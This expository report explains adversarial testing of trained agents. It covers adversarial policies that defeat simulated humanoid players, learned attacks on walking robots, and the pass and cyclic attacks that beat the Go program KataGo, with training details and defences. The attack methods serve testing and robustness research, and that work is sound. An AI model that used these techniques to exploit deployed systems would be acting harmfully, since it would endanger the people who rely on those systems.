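# Using adversarial policies and game attacks to test deep-learning systems automatically

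## What an adversarial test of a trained model is

In an adversarial test of a trained model, an opponent program looks for situations that make the model fail. The opponent may be a search algorithm or a second trained model, and the tester scores it by the failures it causes. Ordinary evaluation instead measures the model's average performance on typical cases. Researchers have run adversarial tests on programs that play board games, control simulated robots, steer cars, warn pilots of collisions and answer questions in text.

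The tests in this report are of deep-learning systems, which are built around a neural network. The network consists of many layers of simple arithmetic, controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights, usually using a lot of data, until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the rules by which the network decides. When the network chooses actions, researchers call its decision rule a policy. A policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. For example, a Go program's policy takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move.

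Many such policies come from reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In a game, the reward is usually just the result. Training also needs an opponent. In self-play, the agent plays against copies of itself, often older ones, so the opposition gets harder as the agent improves.

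Self-play can leave weaknesses in an agent, even though training should correct any that a copy of the agent could exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) points out that idealised versions of self-play converge to play that no opponent can exploit. Practical versions carry no such guarantee. They can cycle through strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to some other choice, and they train the agent only on situations that arise in play against copies of itself.

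### Why a trained model is harder to test than ordinary code

Someone testing a sorting routine knows that it must return the same items in ascending order. The tester can check any output against this requirement and, if the output is wrong, read the code and find the faulty line.

A trained model has no faulty line of code to find, because its decision logic comes from the training data, as *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, explains. Often there is no known right answer either, because people build such models to answer questions they cannot already answer. For example, nobody can say for certain what the best move is in a complicated Go position. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and some of them class machine-learning systems as "non-testable" because of it. Only one of the 144 papers tested a reinforcement learning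 system. Most of the early work dealt with models that label things, which are easier to test than agents that act over time.

Testing is also harder because a policy that outputs probabilities may act differently when it meets the same situation twice, and the environment is often random too. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) concludes from this that a test case can no longer simply list an expected output. One run without a failure proves little, so the tester has to repeat the run and count the failures.

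There are also too many possible inputs for a tester to feasibly cover, according to *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Go, for example, has roughly 10^172 possible states. For an agent that acts over time, the tester would have to cover whole sequences of events, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step.

An average score comes from a tiny sample of the situations a model could face, and it can be excellent while the worst case is terrible. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 1,000 random episodes would see no falls about 99 times out of 100, and would report a perfect score. The average also weights each situation by how often it occurs, but an opponent can deliberately create rare situations. A Go program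 may beat every normal opponent and still lose almost every game to one that steers towards a particular kind of position, as happened to KataGo, the strongest public Go program of its time. A high average is good evidence about typical play, but not about play against such an opponent.

### The adversary, the system under test and the oracle

Every adversarial test has three parts. The system under test is the trained model, together with whatever software surrounds it in use. The adversary controls some part of the situation, such as the other player's moves, the path of another car or the wording of a question. The test oracle is the rule or judge that decides whether a run counts as a failure. The adversary makes its choices, a simulator plays out the run, the oracle gives a verdict, and the adversary uses that verdict to choose what to try next, whereas random testing has no such feedback.

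*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) puts this in symbols. Let **x** be the sequence of disturbances the adversary chooses, and let *f* be the system and its environment running together, so that *f*(**x**) is the resulting sequence of states. Let ψ be the safety property, the condition that an acceptable sequence of states satisfies. The adversary looks for any **x** such that *f*(**x**) violates ψ. In one example, ψ requires that two aircraft never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

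If each run is scored only as pass or fail, the adversary has no signal to guide its search until it finds the first failure. Testers therefore often add a graded score, such as the smallest distance between the two aircraft during the run. The adversary can reduce that distance step by step, even while every run still passes.

Games come with a ready-made oracle, since the rules determine who won. Elsewhere an oracle is harder to build, and a badly designed one spoils the test. For example, if it counts every collision as a failure, the adversary may learn to cause collisions that no driver could have avoided. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* describes a substitute for cases where no rule exists, called a pseudo-oracle. The tester runs several systems built to the same specification on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. This method will miss any mistake that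 all the systems share.

Testers usually hold the system under test fixed while the adversary learns. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) shows that this reduces a two-player game to a one-player problem, because the fixed player, which may act partly at random, becomes part of the adversary's environment. Standard reinforcement learning can then train the adversary, with a reward whenever the system under test loses. Holding the system fixed is also fairly realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

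### Changing the input and acting in a shared environment

The best-known attacks on neural networks alter the input directly. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network mislabels it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies these as evasion attacks. Similar changes to the images that a game-playing or driving agent receives can make the agent act badly.

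To do this outside the laboratory, though, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the network, which other road users don't have. As Gleave and colleagues observe, a pedestrian can step into view but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader in a financial market can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed but cannot alter anyone else's orders.

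An adversarial policy is a more restricted attacker than one that adds noise to the pixels another agent sees. It acts as an ordinary participant in a shared environment and influences what the other agent observes only through its own actions. This helps testers because each failure they find comes with a sequence of permitted moves that produces it, at least in the simulator, whereas a failure found with pixel noise may matter only if somebody tampers with the camera. However, an adversarial policy has fewer ways to influence the system, and testing with one will not show how the system handles a faulty sensor.

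### What the tester can see

How well an adversary can search depends partly on its access to the system under test. With black-box access, the tester sees only the system's behaviour, such as the moves it plays in a game. Gray-box access also lets the tester query the network on chosen inputs, such as a Go position that has never come up in a game. With white-box access, the tester can read the weights and use them to calculate which change to an input would shift the output most. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries black-box access, while Wang and colleagues gave theirs gray-box access.

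Sources define "gray-box" differently, so two gray-box results may have very little in common. For NIST, a gray-box attacker might know the network's architecture but not its weights, or know the weights but not the training data. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count queries on chosen inputs as black-box and use "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, such as the activity of some neurons. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, the term covers logs, system prompts and records of the tools an agent used.

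Testers with more access to a model can generally search for its failures more effectively. Casper and colleagues argue that a tester who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter, and that such testing is unreliable for the very failures that typical test sets miss. Developers can give their own testers full access, but outsiders rarely get it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict external evaluators of the most advanced models to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks. The paper warns that this raises the risk of false negatives, in which an evaluation fails to detect a dangerous capability that the model has.

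A tester can reasonably use an adversary that sees more than any real opponent would, because the aim is to find flaws, and someone with less access may still find them by chance later.

### Exploitability

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, worst-case performance has an exact definition. The value of the game is the average result that a player gets when both sides play perfectly. A best response to a policy is the opponent that does as well as possible against that particular policy. Exploitability is how much the best response gains beyond the value of the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the loss of a policy π as

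δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v* is the value of the game, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π scores on average against it. They average this loss over the two players to get the exploitability of a pair of policies.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is 0. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, it averages 0 points against a copy of itself. An opponent who always plays paper against this player beats rock in 40% of games, loses to scissors in 30% and ties the rest, gaining an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game. Always playing rock would gain 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors would gain 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Any mixture of the three gains a weighted average of these numbers, which cannot exceed 0.1, so the player's exploitability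 is 0.1.

Self-play results would never reveal the flaw, because the player breaks even with itself. A match against a perfect player wouldn't reveal it either. Perfect play here means choosing each option a third of the time, which breaks even against everybody, including someone who always plays rock, so a strong opponent can be a poor tester. Even the right opponent would need many games to reveal the flaw, since over 100 games luck alone typically moves the average by about 0.08 points, nearly as much as the effect itself.

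A program can find the best response in rock-paper-scissors by checking three options. In a larger game, it has to search the whole tree of possible play to calculate the best response exactly, which is infeasible in Go. Testers instead train an adversary and measure how much it gains. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response does at least as well as any trained adversary and may do much better. If training had produced an opponent that plays rock half the time and paper half the time, it would gain 0.05 points a game, and the tester would know only that the exploitability is at least 0.05.

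The gap can be small. Timbers and colleagues trained a neural-network adversary against a player that moved at random in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker for which the exact value can be computed. The adversary recovered 86% of that value. In Go, no exact value is available for comparison.

In games like chess, which have no dice or hidden cards, exploitability can fail to separate strong programs from weak ones. A strong program that always plays the same way and loses to one clever line is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win. That seems right for testing generally, since a flaw that takes an afternoon to find is more urgent than one that takes a month on a large cluster.

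### Finding failures and proving their absence

A single failing run proves that a system can fail, but no number of passing runs proves that it can't. That requires formal verification, which proves that no allowed disturbance leads to a violation. Corso and colleagues note that verification methods scale badly because they have to consider every possible execution. These methods can handle small neural networks, but in their 2020 survey Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of weights generally too large. That leaves failure search, the attempt to find at least one situation in which the system fails. Estimating a failure rate is a separate task because it requires a stated distribution of situations.

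When a search finds no exploit, the system may be robust or the adversary may be weak, and we can't tell which from the result alone. Timbers and colleagues trained adversaries against successive versions of a chess program. They found an exploit for an early version but none for versions with at least twice as much training. They think this is because an untrained adversary never won a game, so it never received a reward to learn from. The chess program was still beatable, since even with its full search switched on, it could beat the standard chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but no higher.

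## Adversarial policies against simulated humanoid players

Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies in 2019, in two-player games between simulated robots. The robots under test had learned by self-play for hundreds of millions of steps and could beat a range of ordinary opponents. Adversaries trained for less than 3% as many steps beat most of these robots, and in two of the games the adversaries won without ever standing up.

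The paper presents this mainly as a security problem, but it adds that adversarial policies can be "a useful tool for uncovering unexpected policy failure modes" even when developers expect no attacker.

### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

In each state *s* of a two-player game, the adversary chooses an action *a* and the system under test chooses an action *u*. The simulator draws the next state *s*′ from a probability distribution *T*(*s*, *a*, *u*), and the adversary receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *u*, *s*′). If both players are learning, an action that works for the adversary now may stop working after the other player's next update.

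Freezing the system under test removes this difficulty. If its policy is π, the adversary's new transition and reward functions are:

*T*′(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *a*, *u*) and *R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *u*, *s*′), with *u* drawn from π(· | *s*).

Only *a* is left to choose. The chance of reaching a particular next state is an average over everything the frozen player might do:

*P*′(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ π(*u* | *s*) · *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *u*), summed over *u*.

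For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the sum becomes an integral. Suppose a runner with a frozen policy dodges left 70% of the time and right 30%, and a blocker who dives left stops the runner only if the runner goes left. For the blocker, diving left is then an action that works 70% of the time, as if the chance of failure came from a slippery floor.

The result is a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem in reinforcement learning. The adversary tries to maximise Σ γ^t *R*′, its total reward over the time steps *t*, where the discount factor γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Even a tester who knows the simulator's physics exactly can't calculate *T*′, because π is a black box, so the adversary has to learn by playing. Some of the robots had a memory, which strictly speaking is part of the state.

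### The games and the results

Gleave and colleagues used four games in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with players from a public collection that other researchers released in 2018. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout. In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids each try to stay standing until the other falls, and *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each robot senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

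The players had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against random older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The adversary received a reward only at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training one adversary took about 8 hours on four processor cores, excluding the time spent finding good training settings, for which the researchers tried 100 random combinations on two of the games. They also trained five adversaries per opponent, from different random starts, and kept the best, which is reasonable when the goal is to find failures.

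In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversarial blocker stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, while the normal blocker, which stands and fights, won 47%. At an equilibrium, neither side can gain by switching policies, so the 39-point gain shows that the runner and the normal blocker had not reached one through self-play.

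The adversary had less success where the rules limited what it could do with its body. In *Sumo Humans* it loses as soon as it falls, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one opponent fell while trying to tackle it. Against two others it won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary trained opponents did. The researchers had also changed the rules so that a player who fell before any contact lost instead of tying, which made it possible to win without touching the opponent.

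### Blinding the runner

An obvious explanation is that the adversary had found a good way to block. To test this, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its observations of the opponent's position with fixed values from a typical starting position, then ran it against the same blockers.

| Blocker | Games the blocker won against the normal runner | Games the blocker won against the blinded runner |
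|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent's position made it do worse against the normal blocker, but it then won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. For a developer, this control also narrows the fault to how the network uses the opponent's position.

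The table also shows why ranking players by strength would be misleading here. Seeing the opponent helps the runner against one blocker but leaves it almost helpless against another. The results resemble rock-paper-scissors, although wrestling and football look like games in which better players beat worse ones.

To test whether any strange opponent would confuse the runner, the researchers tried one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and in sumo, so strangeness alone was not enough in those games. In *Kick and Defend*, however, they won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so some of the adversary's success there required no search. Such opponents take almost no compute to run, so a tester should try them before training any adversary.

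### Looking inside the network

The researchers also recorded the runner's activations, the numbers that the units inside its network produce at each time step. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from 20,000 steps of play against a normal opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the runner's activations were against other opponents. The activations were least probable when the runner played against the adversary.

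This fits the idea that the adversary gives the network unfamiliar inputs, but unfamiliarity alone can't explain its wins, because the randomly moving opponent produced activations that were almost as improbable and hardly ever won. The adversary must have found particular unfamiliar inputs that lead to bad actions. A developer who used improbable activations as an alarm would also get false alarms, since in *Sumo Humans* even other normal opponents produced activations as improbable as those from the random one.

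Gleave and colleagues suspected that a policy is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of its inputs. In sumo, a player observes 24 numbers for the joint positions of a humanoid opponent and 15 for those of a four-legged "ant" robot, and the adversary did much worse in the ant version. This comparison is weak evidence, because the ant is also harder to topple.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, took a simple pushing game in which the attack had failed and let the players send each other messages. An ideal player would ignore these messages because they had no effect on the physics or the score. The attack worked with 50 or more possible messages but not with fewer than 25. Irrelevant inputs alone can thus make a policy exploitable, which is a reason to remove them.

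### Repairing the runner and attacking it again

Gleave and colleagues tried the natural repair, which is to train the runner further against the adversary that beat it. The adversary's win rate fell from almost 90% to around 10%, but the retrained runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. A second version, trained against both opponents, did better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, about ten points more than before the repair.

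The researchers then froze each repaired runner and trained a new adversary against it. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They still lay on the ground, but now they tripped the runner instead of confusing it. The researchers considered this some progress, since tripping is a more ordinary way to win. The same cycle of repair and renewed attack later occurred on a much larger scale with the Go program KataGo.

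They suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead, and Czempin and Gleave tried it in two small games. In laser tag, an adversary needed nearly twice as many training steps to beat an agent trained against 80 opponents as it needed against one trained by plain self-play. Given enough steps, the adversary still won on average. The defence also takes a lot of compute, because every opponent trains for as long as the agent does. With 80 opponents, the developer has to do 81 times the training to make the attacker do about twice as much. In the pushing game, two opponents were enough, perhaps because the game allows only a few strategies.

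Researchers have since used the attack to measure defences. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a policy's exploitability by the success rate of a PPO adversary. It reports that a policy trained as a single player was easier to exploit than almost all those trained with two-player methods, including population training.

### Learned attacks on physical robots

All these falls happened in a simulator. Physical humanoids now play similar games. In *X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), two different models of humanoid robot boxed each other using policies trained in simulation against a growing population of opponents. But the best evidence that learned attacks carry over to hardware comes from robots that were just walking.

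Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics contest held underground, had used one of these controllers, which rarely failed in the field. The researchers froze the controller and trained an adversary with PPO, as in the humanoid games. The adversary changes the robot's estimate of its own orientation and the steering commands it receives. No bystander could do this, so the adversary is not an adversarial policy in the strict sense.

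To keep the attack realistic, the researchers limited the error in orientation to 3 degrees and restricted how fast it could change. The robot's own estimator makes errors of almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. Within these limits, an adversary trained in simulation made the physical robot lose its balance on flat ground. To protect the robot, the researchers stopped the trials just before it hit the floor. When they scaled the error down to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the robot. This agreement is encouraging for testers, because the simulator predicted both the fall and roughly how large an error the real robot could tolerate.

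Shi and colleagues also compared their adversary with four standard push tests on a simulated walking robot with a simpler controller. The standard tests, which used random or maximum-strength pushes, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same limit of 100 newtons in each direction, made the robot fall every time. They then gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

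The rules of the humanoid games already defined failure, but for the walking robot the researchers had to define it through the adversary's reward. When they reversed the reward that had taught the robot to walk, the adversary made it walk badly but never made it fall. They had to penalise the adversary for every step on which the robot had not yet failed, and add smaller rewards for tilting and shaking it.

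The repair also held up better than in the humanoid games. The researchers retrained the DARPA controller in simulation, with the adversary replacing the usual random disturbances 5% of the time. New adversaries could not topple the repaired controller in simulation or on the robot, even with errors of up to 5 degrees. The controller still followed commands about as accurately as before. The repair may have held up better because this adversary controls only a few numbers within narrow limits, whereas a humanoid opponent can use its whole body. But one round of repair is not always enough. In another of the researchers' experiments, a controller that had learned to withstand pushes to the left still fell when pushed to the right, until a second adversary exposed the problem.

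Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, attacked controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Their adversary received a penalty for each step on which it interfered, so it learned to attack selectively. It did not interfere on flat ground but attacked as the robot began to climb stairs, which showed the developers where the controller was weak. The attacks were only in simulation, but the researchers tested the retrained controller on the real robot. It climbed the stairs in 17 of 20 trials, against 9 of 20 for a controller trained with random disturbances. On slopes the figures were 18 and 11. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the retrained controller also did better on gravel, sand and grass.

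### Recent attacks on self-play agents

Since 2025, researchers have extended the attack to settings that the original method handled badly or not at all. All the experiments below ran in simulation.

The original reward for the adversary is unsuitable when two agents are supposed to cooperate, because the adversary can refuse to help, which reveals nothing about its partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, therefore allow only adversaries whose behaviour would be the best choice with at least one possible partner. They tested an agent that had learned by self-play in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. It scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary went anticlockwise. That would work well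 with a different partner, so the failure exposed a weakness that the developer could fix.

An adversary can also be a neutral bystander that affects the agents under test only through the shared environment. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained such bystanders, which cut the agents' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

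Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, let an adversary delete one of the agent's legal actions at each decision, as long as at least one remained. In real systems, actions disappear when a motor breaks or a software service shuts down. In a 40-card version of Leduc poker, a self-play agent lost an average of 0.09 points a hand without interference, 0.63 when actions disappeared at random, and 3.00 when the adversary chose them. Some of this difference could come from how often each method deletes an action, so Kujur also compared them in ordinary Leduc poker with the same number of affected situations. There, the agent lost 2.32 points a hand to the adversary and 1.03 to random deletion.

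In these experiments, both players kept learning while actions were missing, which gave the opponent time to learn how to exploit their absence. When Kujur deleted actions only after training had ended, an agent in ordinary Leduc poker went from winning 0.05 points a hand to losing 0.58, compared with losing 2.65 when training continued. The smaller loss is more relevant to a developer who plans to freeze an agent before release.

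## The attack on the Go program KataGo

The agents in the earlier experiments were not exceptionally good at their games, so they may have failed only because they needed more training. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, and Wang and colleagues attacked it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained two adversaries, both of which lose to amateurs. The "pass-adversary" won almost every game when KataGo played without looking ahead. The "cyclic-adversary" won most games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

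### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the probability of winning. KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional when it plays a move the policy head suggests without looking ahead. Normally it also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition to the tree is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches.

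On every visit, the search starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At a position *x* where KataGo is to move, it goes to the next position *c* with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + α · *p*(*c*) · √(*S*(*x*) − 1) / (1 + *S*(*c*)).

Here *V*(*c*) is the average value estimate over all the positions the search has examined from *c* onwards, and *p*(*c*) is the policy head's probability for the move that leads to *c*. *S* is the number of positions in the tree from a given point downwards, and α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has examined less. Suppose α is 1 and the search has examined 81 positions after move A and 19 after move B, with a policy probability of 0.5 for each. If A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.5, the formula gives A about 0.66 and B 0.75. The search therefore visits B next because it has examined B less, even though B has the lower average. On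 the opponent's turns, the search looks for the move that is worst for KataGo. After the last visit, KataGo usually plays the move that received the most visits.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players at roughly 128 visits per move. But the search still relies on the network to evaluate the positions where the tree ends. If the network evaluates a group of stones wrongly, searching helps only when it goes deep enough to reach the consequences.

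### The rules that matter for the attacks

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board. A group still on the board is "dead" if its owner can't prevent its capture.

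A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for each of their own stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones enclose. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. The computer rules in these experiments don't include this step, so a player generally has to capture dead stones to remove them.

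### Training the adversaries

In papers on attacks, the victim is the system under test, and Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Otherwise the training resembles KataGo's own. The adversary has a policy head and a value head, and it uses tree search to improve on the policy head's suggestions.

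The attack mainly changes the search. An ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that looks best for the opponent, so it gives a low value to a trap that a competent player would avoid. Wang and colleagues' version, Adversarial MCTS, instead samples the reply from KataGo's policy head. If KataGo would fall into the trap 90% of the time, about 90% of the visits to that position continue into the trap, and the search gives a high value to the move that sets it. The tester needs gray-box access because the search has to query KataGo's network.

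The policy head gives the moves KataGo would play without search, so this model underestimates KataGo's strength when it searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each KataGo turn in the tree, but this multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits. The researchers therefore trained with the policy-head version and used the more accurate one only for some tests.

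The adversary's network starts with random weights. Gray-box access doesn't allow copying KataGo's weights, and a random start also makes training more likely to find something other than ordinary good play. But a random player loses to KataGo essentially every time, the same problem Timbers and colleagues had in chess. Wang and colleagues addressed this in two ways. First, a KataGo-style network also learns to predict details such as which player will end up owning each point on the board, so the adversary learns something even from games it loses.

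The researchers also trained the adversary on a curriculum, a series of ever stronger opponents. KataGo's developers publish versions saved throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one. It moved to the next version once it won more than half of its games. After it reached the strongest version, the researchers increased KataGo's search in steps, from one visit per move to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate for most of these steps. The cyclic adversary's curriculum had 28 steps in all. This adversary's network is much smaller than KataGo's and needs about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

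### The pass attack

The pass-adversary claims one corner of the board and leaves stones scattered around the rest, most of which KataGo controls. KataGo then passes without capturing the scattered stones. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Because of the scattered stones, KataGo gets no points for much of the area it seems to control, and the adversary wins with the points from its corner.

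The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86 points. Training this adversary took 20.4 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is 0.13% of the compute that went into KataGo.

KataGo lost under rules it had been trained to play by, though a Go player might object that it had really won and lost only on a technicality. The researchers used rules that had been at least as common in KataGo's training as any others, and the network receives the rules as part of its input. They had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass earlier, as people do.

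To check that passing caused KataGo's losses, the researchers patched the program so that it could not pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,000 games. This control serves the same purpose as blinding the runner in the humanoid games.

The patch, however, introduced a new fault. In a position that Go players call *seki*, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it had to move and lose its stones. The researchers discovered this when they trained another adversary, this time starting from an early KataGo network, which won by repeatedly setting up such positions. Developers who patch a system after an adversarial test should run the test again on the patched version.

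A tester could have found some of the original weakness without training an adversary. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. Playing white, it won 45% of games against the unpatched KataGo without search, mostly because of the 6.5 extra points white receives. Neither this program nor their other scripted opponents worked well once KataGo used four visits per move. KataGo needed only 32 visits per move to defeat the pass-adversary.

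### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a different and much more serious flaw. The attack also works on the unpatched program, as these results show:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the cyclic-adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

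The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction, but KataGo should have won practically all of those games. At ten million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

In a typical game, KataGo is far ahead from the start. In one game that the researchers analysed in detail, its estimated chance of winning was above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group, in one quarter of the board, that any player would consider dead. KataGo's stones surrounded this group and joined up behind it, forming a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary slowly encircled the ring from outside. KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience of Go might find, but it didn't,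 and from move 189 the ring was lost.

In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. The attack either captures a huge group or fails completely. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website of game records, includes games against KataGo with ten million visits. In those games, the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

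This adversary took far more compute to train than the pass-adversary. Training took 2,223 V100 days, or about six years on a single processor, which is 14% of KataGo's training compute. Most of that went into KataGo's own search during the practice games, since the adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had in training. A tester could have stopped much earlier, because the adversary already won 65% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits after 750 V100 days, and 94% after 1,206.

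Less than halfway through training, the adversary was winning with a trick related to the ring attack. KataGo would build a large group, often not a ring, and did not detect that the group was running out of liberties. This worked only when KataGo played without search. The adversary later switched to rings, and near the end of training it began to beat KataGo consistently even when KataGo used search. One training run can reveal several flaws, and a tester who examines only the final adversary will miss the earlier ones.

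### Why more search does not remove the flaw

More search helps KataGo. The researchers took ten games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

But the adversary can respond by making the capture unavoidable earlier. In 25 games that an earlier version of the adversary won against KataGo with little search, the last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that the final version won against KataGo with ten million visits, it came an average of 8.4 moves before. The number of possible continuations multiplies with every extra move, so two more moves can require a lot more search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion visits for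 each.

Search is therefore a useful but unreliable defence, and a tester has to attack the system at the search setting its users will have. The pass attack would look devastating in a test without search but harmless in one with 32 visits, and a tester who used a cyclic-adversary from the middle of training might conclude that search had solved the problem.

### A specific blind spot

Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that took little computation to train compared with KataGo and that a player much weaker than KataGo could beat, because beating KataGo does not by itself reveal a flaw of this kind. Nobody plays Go perfectly, and anyone with enough computers could keep training a copy of KataGo until it beat the original. That would only show that KataGo could be better, which everybody already knows.

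Both of their adversaries meet this test. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the pass-adversary overwhelmingly and the cyclic-adversary by a smaller margin. The cyclic-adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. If it had beaten KataGo through general skill, it would have beaten these people easily, so it must be winning through something particular to KataGo. The comparison is imperfect because the adversary's search still modelled its human opponents as if they were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of these opponents would have made much difference, since their adversaries often do poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

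The result also counts against an earlier argument that games like Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as players improve. That argument implies that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A should mostly disappear at KataGo's level.

A developer whose program loses to a generally stronger player may need to give it more training of the usual kind. If the program loses to a beginner who always wins in the same way, the developer can investigate the particular kind of position involved.

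### Other programs and a human player

The researchers tested the cyclic-adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even these low win rates are notable, because the best human players almost never beat such programs and the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

Better evidence that the attack transfers to other programs comes from games played by Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, a strong amateur. Pelrine studied the adversary's games, learned to carry out the attack without a computer, and won 14 of 15 games on KGS against its highest-ranked KataGo program, which had no connection to the researchers. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage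 with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Leela Zero lost to the same method at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

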